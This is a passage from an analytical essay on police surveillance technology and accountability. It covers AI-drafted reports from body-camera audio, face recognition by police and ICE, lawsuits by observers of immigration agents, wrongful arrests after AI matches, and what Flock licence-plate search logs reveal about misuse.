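Drafting reports from body-camera transcripts favours the officer's version even when the transcript is accurate. The microphone is on the officer's chest, so it picks up the officer's voice most clearly. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript includes the shout but not the man's stillness, and the draft may say he resisted. The officer reads the draft before writing anything from memory, which raises the same problem as watching the video before giving a statement. The prosecutor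 later receives a report and a recording that seem to support each other, although the report came from the recording.

Separating the software's words from the officer's requires the first draft. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, it found that the product did not save that draft. Officers pasted the text into their department's own system and edited it there. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". A California law in force since January 2026 requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and to record which officer used the software and which footage it drew on.

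A saved draft could restrain an officer in a way that an ordinary report can't. If the software included a man's complaint that he couldn't breathe and the officer deleted it, a defence lawyer could see the deletion. Without the draft, the lawyer could still compare the report with the audio, but would not know that the officer had read the sentence and deleted it.

### The case for these uses

R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) opens with a security shift at a crowded county fair. The dispatcher sends an alert for a missing 15-year-old girl last seen two counties away. The fairground is full of teenagers who nearly fit the description, and then a voice points out a possible match.

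With one face on the list and 10,000 people at the fair, the same software would produce an average of one false alert in every hundred fairs. Even if it confused teenagers ten times as often as adults, it would produce one in every ten fairs. A short list chosen because the person may be nearby produces few errors, and officers need it only until they find the girl. This supports a temporary search for a named person in danger, but gives much less support to a standing list of 7,000 people, most of whom the police have flagged but are not seeking.

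Finding wanted suspects is a stronger reason for a standing list. Police in London made 1,300 arrests with live face recognition in two years, the Associated Press reported in December 2025. Officers weren't wearing those cameras, and the figure doesn't show how many suspects the police would have caught anyway. Without the cameras, though, some would probably have stayed free for longer, and their victims also have an interest in their arrest. Edmonton's police also hope that a warning about a dangerous person nearby will let officers call for help. A warning might equally make an officer quicker to draw a weapon, so a later trial would have to measure police use of force as well as officer injuries.

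### Limits on the cameras

Lawmakers have mostly tried to limit live face matching. The European Union bans police from scanning faces in public in real time, except for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism, and several American states and dozens of cities have restricted police use of face recognition in other ways. Ireland's justice minister agreed in 2023 to leave face recognition out of the bill that authorised body cameras and put it in a separate bill, according to Biometric Update's *Irish police start €10M facial recognition body cam procurement*. Legislators could then vote for body cameras to hold police accountable without also voting for face recognition.

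A ban on live matching doesn't stop police from searching the stored video later, as ICE's directive allows. A department could close this gap by keeping accountability footage in a separate store. Complaint investigators, courts and the people recorded could use the footage, but detectives could open it only to investigate the incident it recorded, and nobody could run a face search across it. Detectives would sometimes miss a real lead, such as a murder suspect in the background of a traffic stop, but a court order could permit an exception in cases that serious.

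Deleting non-matches is the usual safeguard where live matching is legal. The software discards the template of anyone who isn't on the list, ideally within seconds, so the police don't build up a record of where everyone has been. On a body camera this protects people less than it seems to, because the video is kept and software can make the template again from it. Deletion works only if the video is also stored separately or kept for a short time. Outsiders also need a way to confirm the deletion. For instance, an auditor could inspect the system after a volunteer has walked past.

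### When a camera becomes a surveillance tool

A police force's stated purpose for its cameras is a poor test of whether it uses them to watch the public. The Edmonton Police Service says its cameras are meant to capture interactions that are, or could become, investigative or related to law enforcement, which is broad enough to include almost anything. Whether the footage helps the police doesn't settle the question either, because prosecutors have routinely used it against suspects from the start.

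A better test of whether a police camera has become a surveillance tool is whom its software examines. If the software examines the encounter the officer was recording, including the officer's conduct, the footage is still a record that both sides can use if both have access to it. The camera is a surveillance tool once the software examines people who merely came into view, to find out who they are or whether the police have an interest in them.

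Report drafting, translation and the alerts about escalating arguments pass this test, although report drafting favours the officer. The licence reader passes narrowly, because the officer has already stopped the driver and could make the same check by radio. Edmonton's matching fails because it covered bystanders. The search for the missing girl also fails, though many people would still want it. A use that fails isn't necessarily wrong, but public support for cameras that watch the police can't justify it, so legislators should vote on it separately.

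Officials can apply the test before buying a system by asking the supplier how many people the software will try to identify for each person an officer has a reason to speak to. An ordinary body camera identifies no one, but the software in Edmonton tried to identify everyone whose face was clear enough to match.

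## People who record officers, and officers who identify them

A bystander's phone satisfies the first two premises by itself. It records the officer, and the file belongs to someone outside the department, so the police can't leave the camera off or decide when to release the video. But the person filming has to stand within sight of the officers, and some officers now carry phones they can use to identify that person.

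### The right to record

American law on filming the police comes mostly from the federal appeals courts, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it directly. In 2007 Simon Glik, a lawyer, used his phone to film officers arresting a man on Boston Common, and they arrested Glik under the state's wiretapping law. Prosecutors dropped one charge, a judge dismissed the others, and Glik sued. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the First Circuit, the appeals court for four New England states and Puerto Rico, refused the officers qualified immunity and called filming officials in public "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty". In *Gericke v. Begin* (2014), the court extended the right to traffic stops. Officers may restrict filming only if they have reasonable grounds to think that it is obstructing their work or soon will.

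Most other appeals courts recognise a similar right. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, has been more hesitant. In 2023 it granted immunity to officers who had tear-gassed two legal observers in St. Louis in 2015, partly because no earlier ruling had clearly established a right to observe the police.

These rulings help mostly after the event. Boston paid Glik $170,000 in 2012, more than four years after his arrest. An officer can still stop someone from filming by arresting them, even if a judge later dismisses the charges. The right to film in public also doesn't stop officers from filming the people who record them.

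### The video of George Floyd's death

On the night of 25 May 2020, Minneapolis police issued a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". It said a man had resisted officers, who handcuffed him, noticed he seemed to be in medical distress and called an ambulance. It left out that one of them, Derek Chauvin, had knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed this from the pavement and posted the video on Facebook within hours. The city fired Chauvin and three colleagues the next day. In April 2021 a jury that had heard Frazier testify convicted Chauvin of murder, and the other three later went to prison too.

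The officers' body cameras were running, so the department had its own video of the killing when it published a statement that mentioned the cameras but left out the cause of death. The public did not see that footage until the summer. Frazier's video mattered so much because the department could not delay its release.

Similar videos have led to much less. In 2014 Ramsey Orta filmed a New York officer, Daniel Pantaleo, with an arm around Eric Garner's neck as Garner said he couldn't breathe. A grand jury declined to indict Pantaleo, and the police department took five years to fire him. Both videos reached millions of people, so the different outcomes depended on prosecutors, jurors and police chiefs, whose decisions determine whether the fourth premise holds.

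### Whether public scandals reduce policing

Officers who fear becoming the subject of a viral video may avoid encounters, and crime may then rise. The best-known evidence comes from *Policing the Police* (2020), in which the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied federal and state investigations into whether police departments had a pattern of unlawful conduct. On average, homicides and total crime fell after investigations that had not followed a viral incident. But crime rose in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson, where the investigation followed a death that had drawn national attention. Devi and Fryer estimate that these cities had almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra felonies over the next two years.

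Devi and Fryer mainly attribute the rise in crime to officers doing much less. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after officials announced the investigation. In Riverside they fell by 54%, and in St. Louis, next to Ferguson, officers' self-initiated work fell by 46%. Devi and Fryer also tested whether residents' loss of trust in the police could explain the rise in crime, and concluded that this explanation did not fit the data.

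Five cities are a small sample, and Chicago, by far the largest, strongly influences the totals. Chicago's police also changed their procedures weeks after the investigation began. From January 2016, an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a new state law required officers to complete a much longer form for every stop. Paul Cassell and Richard Fowles (2018) blamed that agreement for the fall in stops and the rise in homicides. Their account also links less policing to more killing, but it doesn't involve fear of viral videos.

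The study also provides little evidence about bystanders' phones. Baltimore was the only city where a bystander's video showed officers handling the person who died. The Chicago video came from a police dashboard camera, and the Riverside shooting happened in 1998, before camera phones. Devi and Fryer's evidence therefore concerns scandals followed by investigations, in cities where protest and anger at the police arrived together. Their results are a good reason to watch for police withdrawal after a scandal, but weak evidence that filming officers in ordinary encounters has the same effect. The body-camera trials found no clear drop in police activity on average.

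### Two deaths in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, during a surge of immigration enforcement in Minneapolis, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, who was at the wheel of her car. Seventeen days later, federal officers shot and killed Alex Pretti. Both had been observing immigration agents, according to States Newsroom's *Suit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026).

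Senior officials called both of them domestic terrorists. Officials also called Pretti a "would-be assassin", but bystanders' videos contradicted them, showing him holding a phone as officers closed in. Michael Khalili, another Minneapolis observer, told NPR that the videos were "the only reason why the government's lies fell apart", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026).

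Video did less to settle how Good died. Officials said Good had tried to run the agent over. Several people filmed the shooting, including the agent, with a phone, but viewers disagreed about whether Good was steering towards the agent or away. A recording is most useful when it contradicts a specific claim, such as that Pretti was an assassin, and less useful when the dispute is over what someone intended or feared in a second or two.

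### What Mobile Fortify and its companion app do

ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, the app that scans faces from an agent's phone, in May 2025. According to 404 Media, the government databases it searches include CBP's photographs of travellers at the border, so a US citizen who has never been arrested can be in them. The plaintiffs in a Maine lawsuit say the databases hold about 200 million images. The figure in federal records that Bloomberg reviewed is 1.2 billion, perhaps because the two figures cover different databases.

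The Maine plaintiffs, like Illinois and Chicago, say that DHS keeps the scans for fifteen years. They add that it also keeps the location of each scan. According to an internal DHS document published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan.

DHS stores the photos in its Automated Targeting System, which it also uses to monitor members of its trusted traveller programmes. These include Global Entry, which gives vetted travellers a faster route through border control. A record made in a car park in Minnesota could therefore affect how someone is treated at an airport.

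Agents can also scan number plates. Since November 2025, ICE has used an app called Mobile Companion, which shows where a car has been seen before and adds data from commercial brokers, such as the owner's address, phone number and associates. Agents can put a plate on a watchlist and get an alert whenever a camera in a national network records it. If an observer parks near an arrest, agents may therefore learn the observer's home address by scanning the plate.

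### Two observers in Maine

ICE sent teams to Maine in January 2026 for an operation it called "Catch of the Day". On 21 January, Elinor Hilton filmed agents making an arrest outside a Home Depot in South Portland. Agents filmed Hilton in return, one of them from about six inches away. One told Hilton that anyone who kept coming to such events would be "on a domestic terrorist watchlist" and that agents would come to Hilton's house that night.

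Two days later, Colleen Fagan filmed agents in a car park. One appeared to film Fagan's face while the other photographed Fagan's number plate. When Fagan said that recording wasn't illegal, the second agent replied, "Exactly, that's what we're doing." Asked why he was taking down Fagan's information, he said, "we have a nice little database", and added that Fagan was now considered a domestic terrorist. Fagan's phone captured the exchange, but the agent was masked and did not identify himself.

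Hilton and Fagan sued in February in the case now called *Hilton v. Mullin*. They alleged that DHS had an unwritten policy of collecting observers' data to scare them off, and asked for an emergency order against it. The government's lawyers answered that the agents had made "empty threats" contrary to DHS policy, which forbids staff to target people for exercising their First Amendment rights. ICE and its investigative arm said they had searched their databases and found neither woman's information. A supervisor said he did not condone the conduct and was considering discipline. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, had already denied that the agency kept a database tracking US citizens, as Joffe-Block reported in *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026).

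The judge denied the emergency order on 23 March. In U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the judge found that the plaintiffs had shown two days of conduct contrary to DHS policy, and that some images of them remained on agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit required the agents to preserve the images. The plaintiffs had not shown that a watchlist or an unwritten policy existed. They did not know whether the agents had run their faces or plates through Mobile Fortify or Mobile Companion, or whether the phones belonged to the government. The judge also noted that the government said only that these two people were not in a database of observers, and carefully avoided saying that no such database existed.

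The judge compared this thin record with a Los Angeles case. There, nearly 50 journalists, observers and protesters had given sworn accounts, and a judge had found a widespread practice of violating their rights. Brin recommended pooling accounts in this way. Two recordings proved what a few agents had said, but proving an agency's policy would take many more accounts or the agency's own files.

The judge also found the order that Hilton and Fagan wanted too vague, since agents would have to guess what counted as peaceful observation. An appeals court had just suspended a similar order in *Tincher v. Noem*, a case brought by protesters and observers in Minneapolis. The plaintiffs allege that agents met lawful conduct with force, intimidation and arrests, according to the Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection's *Coalition of 39 Former DOJ Staff Urges Court to Hold ICE* (2026).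 Government lawyers in Maine also raised the problem of how agents would recognise the two women they had to leave alone. The order was meant to stop agents from identifying the women, but obeying it might have required agents to do so.

The judge restated the right to film officials in public and did not endorse what the agents had done. Training and discipline could correct misconduct by a few agents, the judge wrote, while an agency-wide policy would need stronger action from a court. The judge could not yet tell which had happened.

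### What the plaintiffs say they found in discovery

In April, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that represents the plaintiffs, added a married couple, Polyxenia Pantos and Carlyn Williams, to the case. Pantos had observed agents while driving Williams's car. According to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), someone from DHS phoned Williams the same day and warned that Pantos might go on a domestic terrorism watchlist. Border officers later detained both of them for extra screening on their way back from Canada.

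The court then allowed limited discovery, which gave the plaintiffs documents and sworn testimony about two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. They describe the results in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October. They say that the agent who phoned Williams had created an investigative record on Williams, and that this record led to the detention at the border. They also say that he tried and failed to create one on Hilton, and created others on observers he described as "professional protestors".

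The plaintiffs also say that agents have made a practice of leading observers back to the observers' own homes. They say that when one team reported doing this, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." A witness chosen to speak for the government testified that agents who do this are acting within the scope of their job, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. The plaintiffs say that an agent led Hilton home in June, three months after the government told the judge that its agents had been reminded of the rules, and that no agent has been disciplined.

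This is one side's reading of the evidence, written to win a ruling, and the public version is partly redacted. But the sworn testimony and the command centre's message are much harder to dismiss than the plaintiffs' original inferences. If the court accepts this evidence, it would undercut the government's claim in March that a few agents had acted alone. The plaintiffs responded to the judge's complaint about vagueness by asking for more specific orders, including bans on threatening observers with a watchlist and on leading them to their own homes.

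The court had not ruled on the motion by late November, judging by the filings listed in Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026). The government has also asked the court to dismiss the case. Suing exposed the observers to government requests for information, and in August the two sides argued over whether the First Amendment allowed the observers to withhold it.

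### The EPIC and Common Cause lawsuits

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three observers from Minnesota, South Carolina and California sued DHS in July 2026. In EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), they allege that in 2025 DHS secretly adopted a policy of collecting and keeping information on people who watch its agents. They cite a memo telling agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on groups that included protesters. They also say that DHS dropped a 2023 directive on face recognition without the public process the law requires.

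EPIC relies mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after federal agencies had spied on Americans they considered subversive. The act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". Much of the argument may be about that exception, because agents commonly tell observers that they are impeding an operation. If following an ICE vehicle at a safe distance counts as impeding an operation, the exception could cover records of almost anyone who watches from a car.

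Nicole Cleland, the Minnesota plaintiff, had been following a Border Patrol agent when the agent approached and mentioned having "facial recognition". Three days later, Cleland lost Global Entry membership. CBP told States Newsroom that it does not revoke membership because someone exercises First Amendment rights, but may do so when members cannot show they are low-risk travellers. DHS did not answer the outlet's questions about its policy on recording observers or scanning their faces. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why Cleland lost membership, and CBP could settle this by disclosing its reason.

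Common Cause, which campaigns for government accountability, filed the broadest of the three suits on 10 September in Washington, DC. The 94-page complaint describes seven members' encounters with federal officers in Maryland, Minnesota and New Jersey, and draws on sworn statements from other states. One member says that ICE officers outside a Maryland facility said they had run the member's face through a database and told local police to ban the member from a public car park. Common Cause argues that this amounts to a national policy of retaliation and wants a judge to forbid it everywhere. Appeals judges stopped a much narrower order in Minneapolis for being too broad, so Common Cause may struggle to get a nationwide one even if it proves its facts. Michigan Public's report included no reply from DHS or the Justice Department, and the FBI declined to comment. The Campaign Legal Center,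 which is handling the case, lists it as active.

Khalili, a plaintiff in this suit, has unusually good documentation. After a series of tense exchanges with agents, he asked the state for a record of how often police had looked up his licence, number plate or name. Police had looked him up twice before he began observing, and 55 times since March 2026. CBP revoked his Global Entry membership the day after ICE officers stopped him and photographed him and his plate, then restored it when a journalist asked about it. The count doesn't show why each officer looked him up, but the rise is hard to explain as routine.

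### Observers who stopped

Khalili stopped observing after federal prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiracy to impede or injure an officer. One count concerned a defendant who had followed ICE vehicles across state lines. The charges came on the same day in May that Khalili says a state trooper threatened him with a harassment charge for following ICE. His wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children. Cleland, Pantos and Williams also say they have stopped, while Hilton and Fagan say they have cut back or taken precautions.

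Plaintiffs in these cases have a reason to emphasise such effects, because a court is more likely to help people who can show harm. Nobody appears to have counted observers before and after the threats, and some people evidently kept coming. For example, more observers were arriving to film when agents threatened Hilton at the Home Depot.

The government's defence that the threats were empty doesn't help an observer much. Hilton could not tell in the car park whether a watchlist existed, and more than seven months of litigation produced only partial evidence about it. An empty threat can keep someone at home as effectively as a real one, and making it takes the agent no effort. Those with the most to lose, including immigrants without secure status and people whose jobs depend on a security clearance, are likely to stop observing first. If enough of them stop, more arrests happen with no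 independent camera present, and the first premise fails.

### Citizens who identify officers

Some people have tried to use face recognition to identify police officers. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that compares a photo of a Los Angeles police officer with about 9,000 official headshots released under public records law. Errors are rare because the collection is small. At the rate used earlier, one false match per million comparisons, a search would return a wrong officer about once in 110 attempts. But the site can identify only officers whose headshots the city has released and whose faces are visible in the photo.

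Many immigration agents wear masks. Volunteers have used AI to fill in the hidden part of an agent's face and then searched the web for a match, but the filled-in part is a guess. After Good's death, people circulated AI-generated pictures of the agent without a mask, and some attached the name Steve Grove to them. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who has that name, had nothing to do with the shooting. Wrong matches can lead to mistaken arrests when ICE agents make them and to threats against strangers when crowds do, and neither group has to answer to the people it misidentifies.

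Other tools report where agents are. ICEBlock let users mark sightings on a map, and Apple removed it from its app store in October 2025 after the US attorney general asked it to. The week before, a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that track agents. Live locations can help an attacker, but Apple also removed Eyes Up, which that argument doesn't cover because the app archived videos of past arrests.

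Officials cite officers' safety to justify masks as well. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, said in July 2025 that violence against agents included videotaping them and "doxing them" (publishing their personal details), according to LAist. DHS has claimed that assaults on ICE officers rose by more than 1,000%, but a Colorado Public Radio analysis of court records found that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about a quarter. Still, some of the danger is real. In Los Angeles, three women were indicted after they allegedly followed an ICE agent home, livestreamed the drive and posted the agent's address. Agents in Maine and Minnesota allegedly did something similar when they led observers to the observers' own homes, but a government witness testified that this was part of the job.

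In 2025 California passed one law barring most officers, including federal agents, from covering their faces on duty, and another requiring them to display their agency and a name or badge number. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the mask ban for federal agents because the state had exempted its own police, but let the identification rule stand at that stage. The identification rule is better for accountability. Like a fixed code on redacted video, a badge number lets outsiders connect several incidents to one agent, and observers can quote it in a complaint. It also answers most of the argument that identification endangers agents, because only the agency can look up the number.

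### The same phone in different hands

According to The Maine Monitor's *Lawsuit names 2 ICE agents who allegedly threatened observer*, a court filing in September 2026 publicly named two ICE agents who had allegedly threatened a South Portland man on 22 January for observing them. It took eight months and a federal lawsuit to make their names public, while an agent with the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify can get a person's name from a photograph on the spot.

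Better tools for observers would shorten those eight months, but agents would still have powers that observers lack. If an observer had a perfect face-search app and agents wore no masks, the observer could complain, sue or publish an agent's name. The agent could still detain the observer, open an investigative record or send a warning that border officers would see. Schneier's objection would therefore hold even if both sides had the same tools.

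Observers in Maine made some progress when their recordings reached a court. Because of Fagan's video, the government had to admit that the agent's words broke its own policy. The plaintiffs then got access to messages and testimony that no bystander could have filmed, because a judge was willing to order it. They got this far only because four people were willing to give the government their names.

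## Checking database searches and automated alerts

After a face recognition search led detectives to Angela Lipps, officers arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never visited the state. The authorities dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, after 163 days. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) puts her detention at six months, while CNN's Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, says more than five. The match may not account for all of that time, because her lawsuit says Tennessee first dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. After her extradition, she could not pay a $100,000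 bond.

That October, an AI system connected to a surveillance camera flagged a crisp packet in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket as a gun while he sat outside his high school near Baltimore. Police forced him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*. The principal told families that security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but that the principal had still reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

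A body camera could have recorded either arrest in full without capturing the mistake. In Tennessee, the footage would have shown officers carrying out a warrant that a judge had signed.

### What an outsider would need to see

Fargo's police had no face recognition software. Detectives in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures from the internet. Clearview returned Lipps as a possible match, and West Fargo passed the result to Fargo. Fargo's police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the city's detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo also searched the surveillance pictures of the woman who used the ID.

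The person carrying a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph, so the software could have matched the photograph perfectly and still led police to the wrong woman. A stricter threshold would not have prevented this, but anyone who knew which picture West Fargo had submitted could have spotted the problem. The table lists what a reviewer would need in order to check a search or an alert.

| Record | What it would let a reviewer check | In Lipps's case |
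| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Whether police submitted the right image or number plate | The photograph on a fake ID |
| Stated reason | Whether the search belonged to a real investigation | A fraud case in West Fargo |
| Candidate list | Who else the software returned, and how close the scores were | Not reported |
| Threshold | How weak a match the software would still return | Not reported |
| Human check | Who compared which pictures | Fargo's detectives misunderstood which picture West Fargo had used |
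| Outcome | Whether the search led to the right person | Charges dismissed |

The public learned about the fake ID in March 2026, three months after Lipps's release. Fargo's police chief then introduced internal checks, banning the use of other departments' face recognition and requiring a monthly report to a commander of all face recognition identifications. Lipps is suing the city, which denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

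ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* lists her among people whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. Such lists include only errors that led to an arrest and became public. Without records of the other searches, nobody can calculate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests.

### The fields in a Flock log

Licence plate readers offer a better test of reciprocal monitoring, because outsiders have obtained millions of entries from their audit logs. Most come from Flock Safety, whose more than 120,000 cameras across the United States record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officers can search by plate or by a description of the car, such as its colour or bumper stickers. Many police departments share their cameras with others, so one search can cover thousands of towns.

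*How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide on a website critical of Flock (Have I Been Flocked?), describes three kinds of log. An agency's own log gives the officer's name, the plate, the stated reason, the case number, the number of cameras searched, the time of the search, the period it covered, and any filters and typed description. The network log covers searches by outside agencies, with asterisks in place of the officer's name and the plate. Some agencies also publish a log online, in which codes replace officers' names and the agency chooses the other fields.

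Different fields in the log expose different kinds of misuse. The officer's name and the plate together show when an officer keeps looking up the same person, but normally only that officer's agency sees both. The organisation's name and the reason show what other agencies use a town's cameras for. The camera count shows how far a search reached. No field records the result of the search or what police did with it, so a log can help show that a search was improper but not that it was useful or accurate.

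ACLU of Oregon says that three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, and that the stated reason for a search went into the network log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. One small town's log could therefore reveal searches by police nationwide. Reporters obtained such a log from Danville, Illinois, for 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. It contained more than 4,000 lookups that state and local police had run for federal agencies or that had a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers.

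In another entry, a Texas sheriff's office that searched more than 83,000 cameras gave its reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The office and Flock said deputies were only checking on the woman's welfare, but EFF, the digital-rights group that investigated Draft One, reports that the investigator's affidavit contradicts this. EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

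The logs also recorded routine uses that police had not publicized. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 plate searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their plate searches. EFF found similar checks by police in Delhi Township, Ohio. When EFF asked about them, the department defended the searches and said it would change how it recorded them.

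### Why vague reasons defeat review

A reviewer can check the stated reason for a search only by comparing it with something else, such as a case file. The word "investigation" fits every search, so it gives the reviewer nothing to compare. Dave Maass of EFF told the Wisconsin Examiner (*Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions*, 2025) that this word alone was the reason given for about 14.5% of the 11.4 million searches in a six-month nationwide log, or roughly 1.65 million searches. Another 22,743 searches had only dots in place of a reason.

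The search log of the Waukesha County sheriff's department listed "f" as the reason 806 times, and its case number column was blank. The department said that its deputies document their searches in reports. That may be true, but an outsider could not use the log to find those reports. In Norfolk, Virginia, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that one officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that compiled the database, is suing the city over its cameras.

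A vague reason for a database search makes misuse harder to detect, but it doesn't prove misuse, since most such searches may be ordinary police work. A case number helps more, but only if someone checks the search against the case file, because an officer can enter a real case number for a personal search.

Embarrassment sometimes leads police to correct their behaviour even without a rule. A Waukesha police officer had run nearly 400 searches, entering just a full stop as the reason. After the Wisconsin Examiner asked about this, the department gave the officer extra training and said it had corrected the behaviour. Police in West Allis, which led the state in such searches, did not suggest that their officers had done anything wrong.

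### Officers caught by their own searches

The Institute for Justice's database listed 197 incidents in the autumn of 2026, including mistaken stops and deliberate misuse. In many of the recent entries, an officer was fired, suspended or charged. A deputy in Habersham County, Georgia, lost his job and faced criminal charges after an internal audit found that he had tracked a person he was in a relationship with. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the Savannah police department fired six employees after an optional Flock audit function alerted it to misuse.

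Punishment seems to follow more readily for misuse of database searches than for use of force. Reviewers of a violent arrest have to decide what a reasonable officer would have done, but a reasonable officer would have no need to look up an ex-girlfriend's car. The search log also identifies the officer and is hard to explain away.

But agencies often kept these records for years without reading them, so the records could not deter officers who expected no one to look. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances before his arrest in 2026. A Louisiana deputy looked up his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff fired him only after a reporter asked.

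The recent cases don't show whether misuse has fallen. Departments find more cases when they start checking, so firings could rise even while misuse falls. Measuring deterrence would require applying the same audit to searches made before and after officers learned that someone was reading the log.

The cases that led to punishment also mostly involved officers using the cameras for personal reasons. A whole department carried out Buford's school residency checks, and its officials defended them. Departments can discipline officers for personal use of the cameras, but pressure on a department's own policy has to come from outside it.

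That pressure led Columbus, Ohio, to limit searches of its police cameras. The city found that about 15,000 of 19.6 million searches since November 2023 had been related to immigration, WYSU (2026) reports. The police filtered out such searches, stopped sharing data nationally and, on the mayor's orders, stopped sharing it within the state. Ending outsiders' access removes the need to catch them misusing it. The city calculated that these limits would have cut the 15,000 searches to 300 had they applied from the start.

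### How Flock changed the logs

According to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in June 2025 that every search and its reason would be "preserved permanently" in the log of each agency searched. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reports that the company blocked outside searches of cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia after the immigration and abortion searches became public. State laws there already restricted such sharing, so the logs revealed breaches that the laws alone had not prevented.

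The company also gave agencies more control over what the public sees. In *Policy Pulse*, a post on Flock's website, Thomas (2025) announced that agencies could remove the search reason and the case number from the logs they publish online. Officers would also have to choose an offence from a menu before searching. Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown* says the choice appears in the agency's own log and the network log. The typed reason became optional, according to Have I Been Flocked?, and the menu includes "City Planning/Traffic Analysis".

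Making officers choose the reason for a search from a menu stops them from entering dots, but it also removes the candid entries that made the logs useful, such as "had an abortion, search for female".

Flock had better grounds for worrying about license plates. Several departments released unredacted network logs, and Have I Been Flocked? compiled them into a searchable collection covering 2.3 million plates, some belonging to people in active investigations. Flock responded by sharply cutting the information in its logs and pressing the site's web hosts to act against it, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Redacting the plates would have protected the people searched for, and the logs could still have shown the reasons for the searches.

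In August 2026 Flock announced stricter rules, which all its police customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. Officers will have to link each search to a case number, with exceptions for emergencies that the system flags for review. The standard period for keeping plate data will fall from 30 days to seven. An audit tool will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone in their agency reviews them. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* reports that only about a third of agencies had switched the tool on before the announcement.

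ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objects that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Flock reports that agencies identified more misuse after the tool was introduced, but this doesn't show what the tool misses. Software that looks for unusual behaviour should flag an officer who searches for one plate 165 times, as an officer in Deer Park, Texas, allegedly did. It will probably miss a single search for a former partner, and a practice that a whole department shares will look normal to it. The shorter retention period is the most dependable change, because an officer can't trace a car's movements from a month ago if the data no longer exists.

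### Whether to publish the pictures

Unlike logs of what officers did, camera images show where drivers went. In May 2025 Jose Rodriguez, who lives in Oregon, asked the city of Everett, Washington, for everything its Flock cameras had recorded during one half-hour. The city refused and went to court, where its lawyer argued that a stalker could use such records to learn a victim's routine. Judge Joseph Wilson asked whether the city could "invade everybody's privacy" and still refuse everyone else access. He ruled in February 2026 that the images were public records, according to HeraldNet's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026).

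Another Washington judge had ruled the same way in November in a case involving two smaller cities, Sedro-Woolley and Stanwood, while a third judge had ruled the opposite way. According to HeraldNet's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act*, the November judge accepted that the pictures had "serious privacy implications" but found that the exemption the cities relied on did not cover them. EFF, which campaigns against the cameras, welcomed that ruling as a protection of public access.

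This applies the model of Brin's second city, where everyone can view the cameras, to number plates. Judge Wilson's question is a strong objection to collecting the pictures, but publishing them would let stalkers use them too. Pictures of half an hour of traffic also wouldn't show whether any officer had misused the system.

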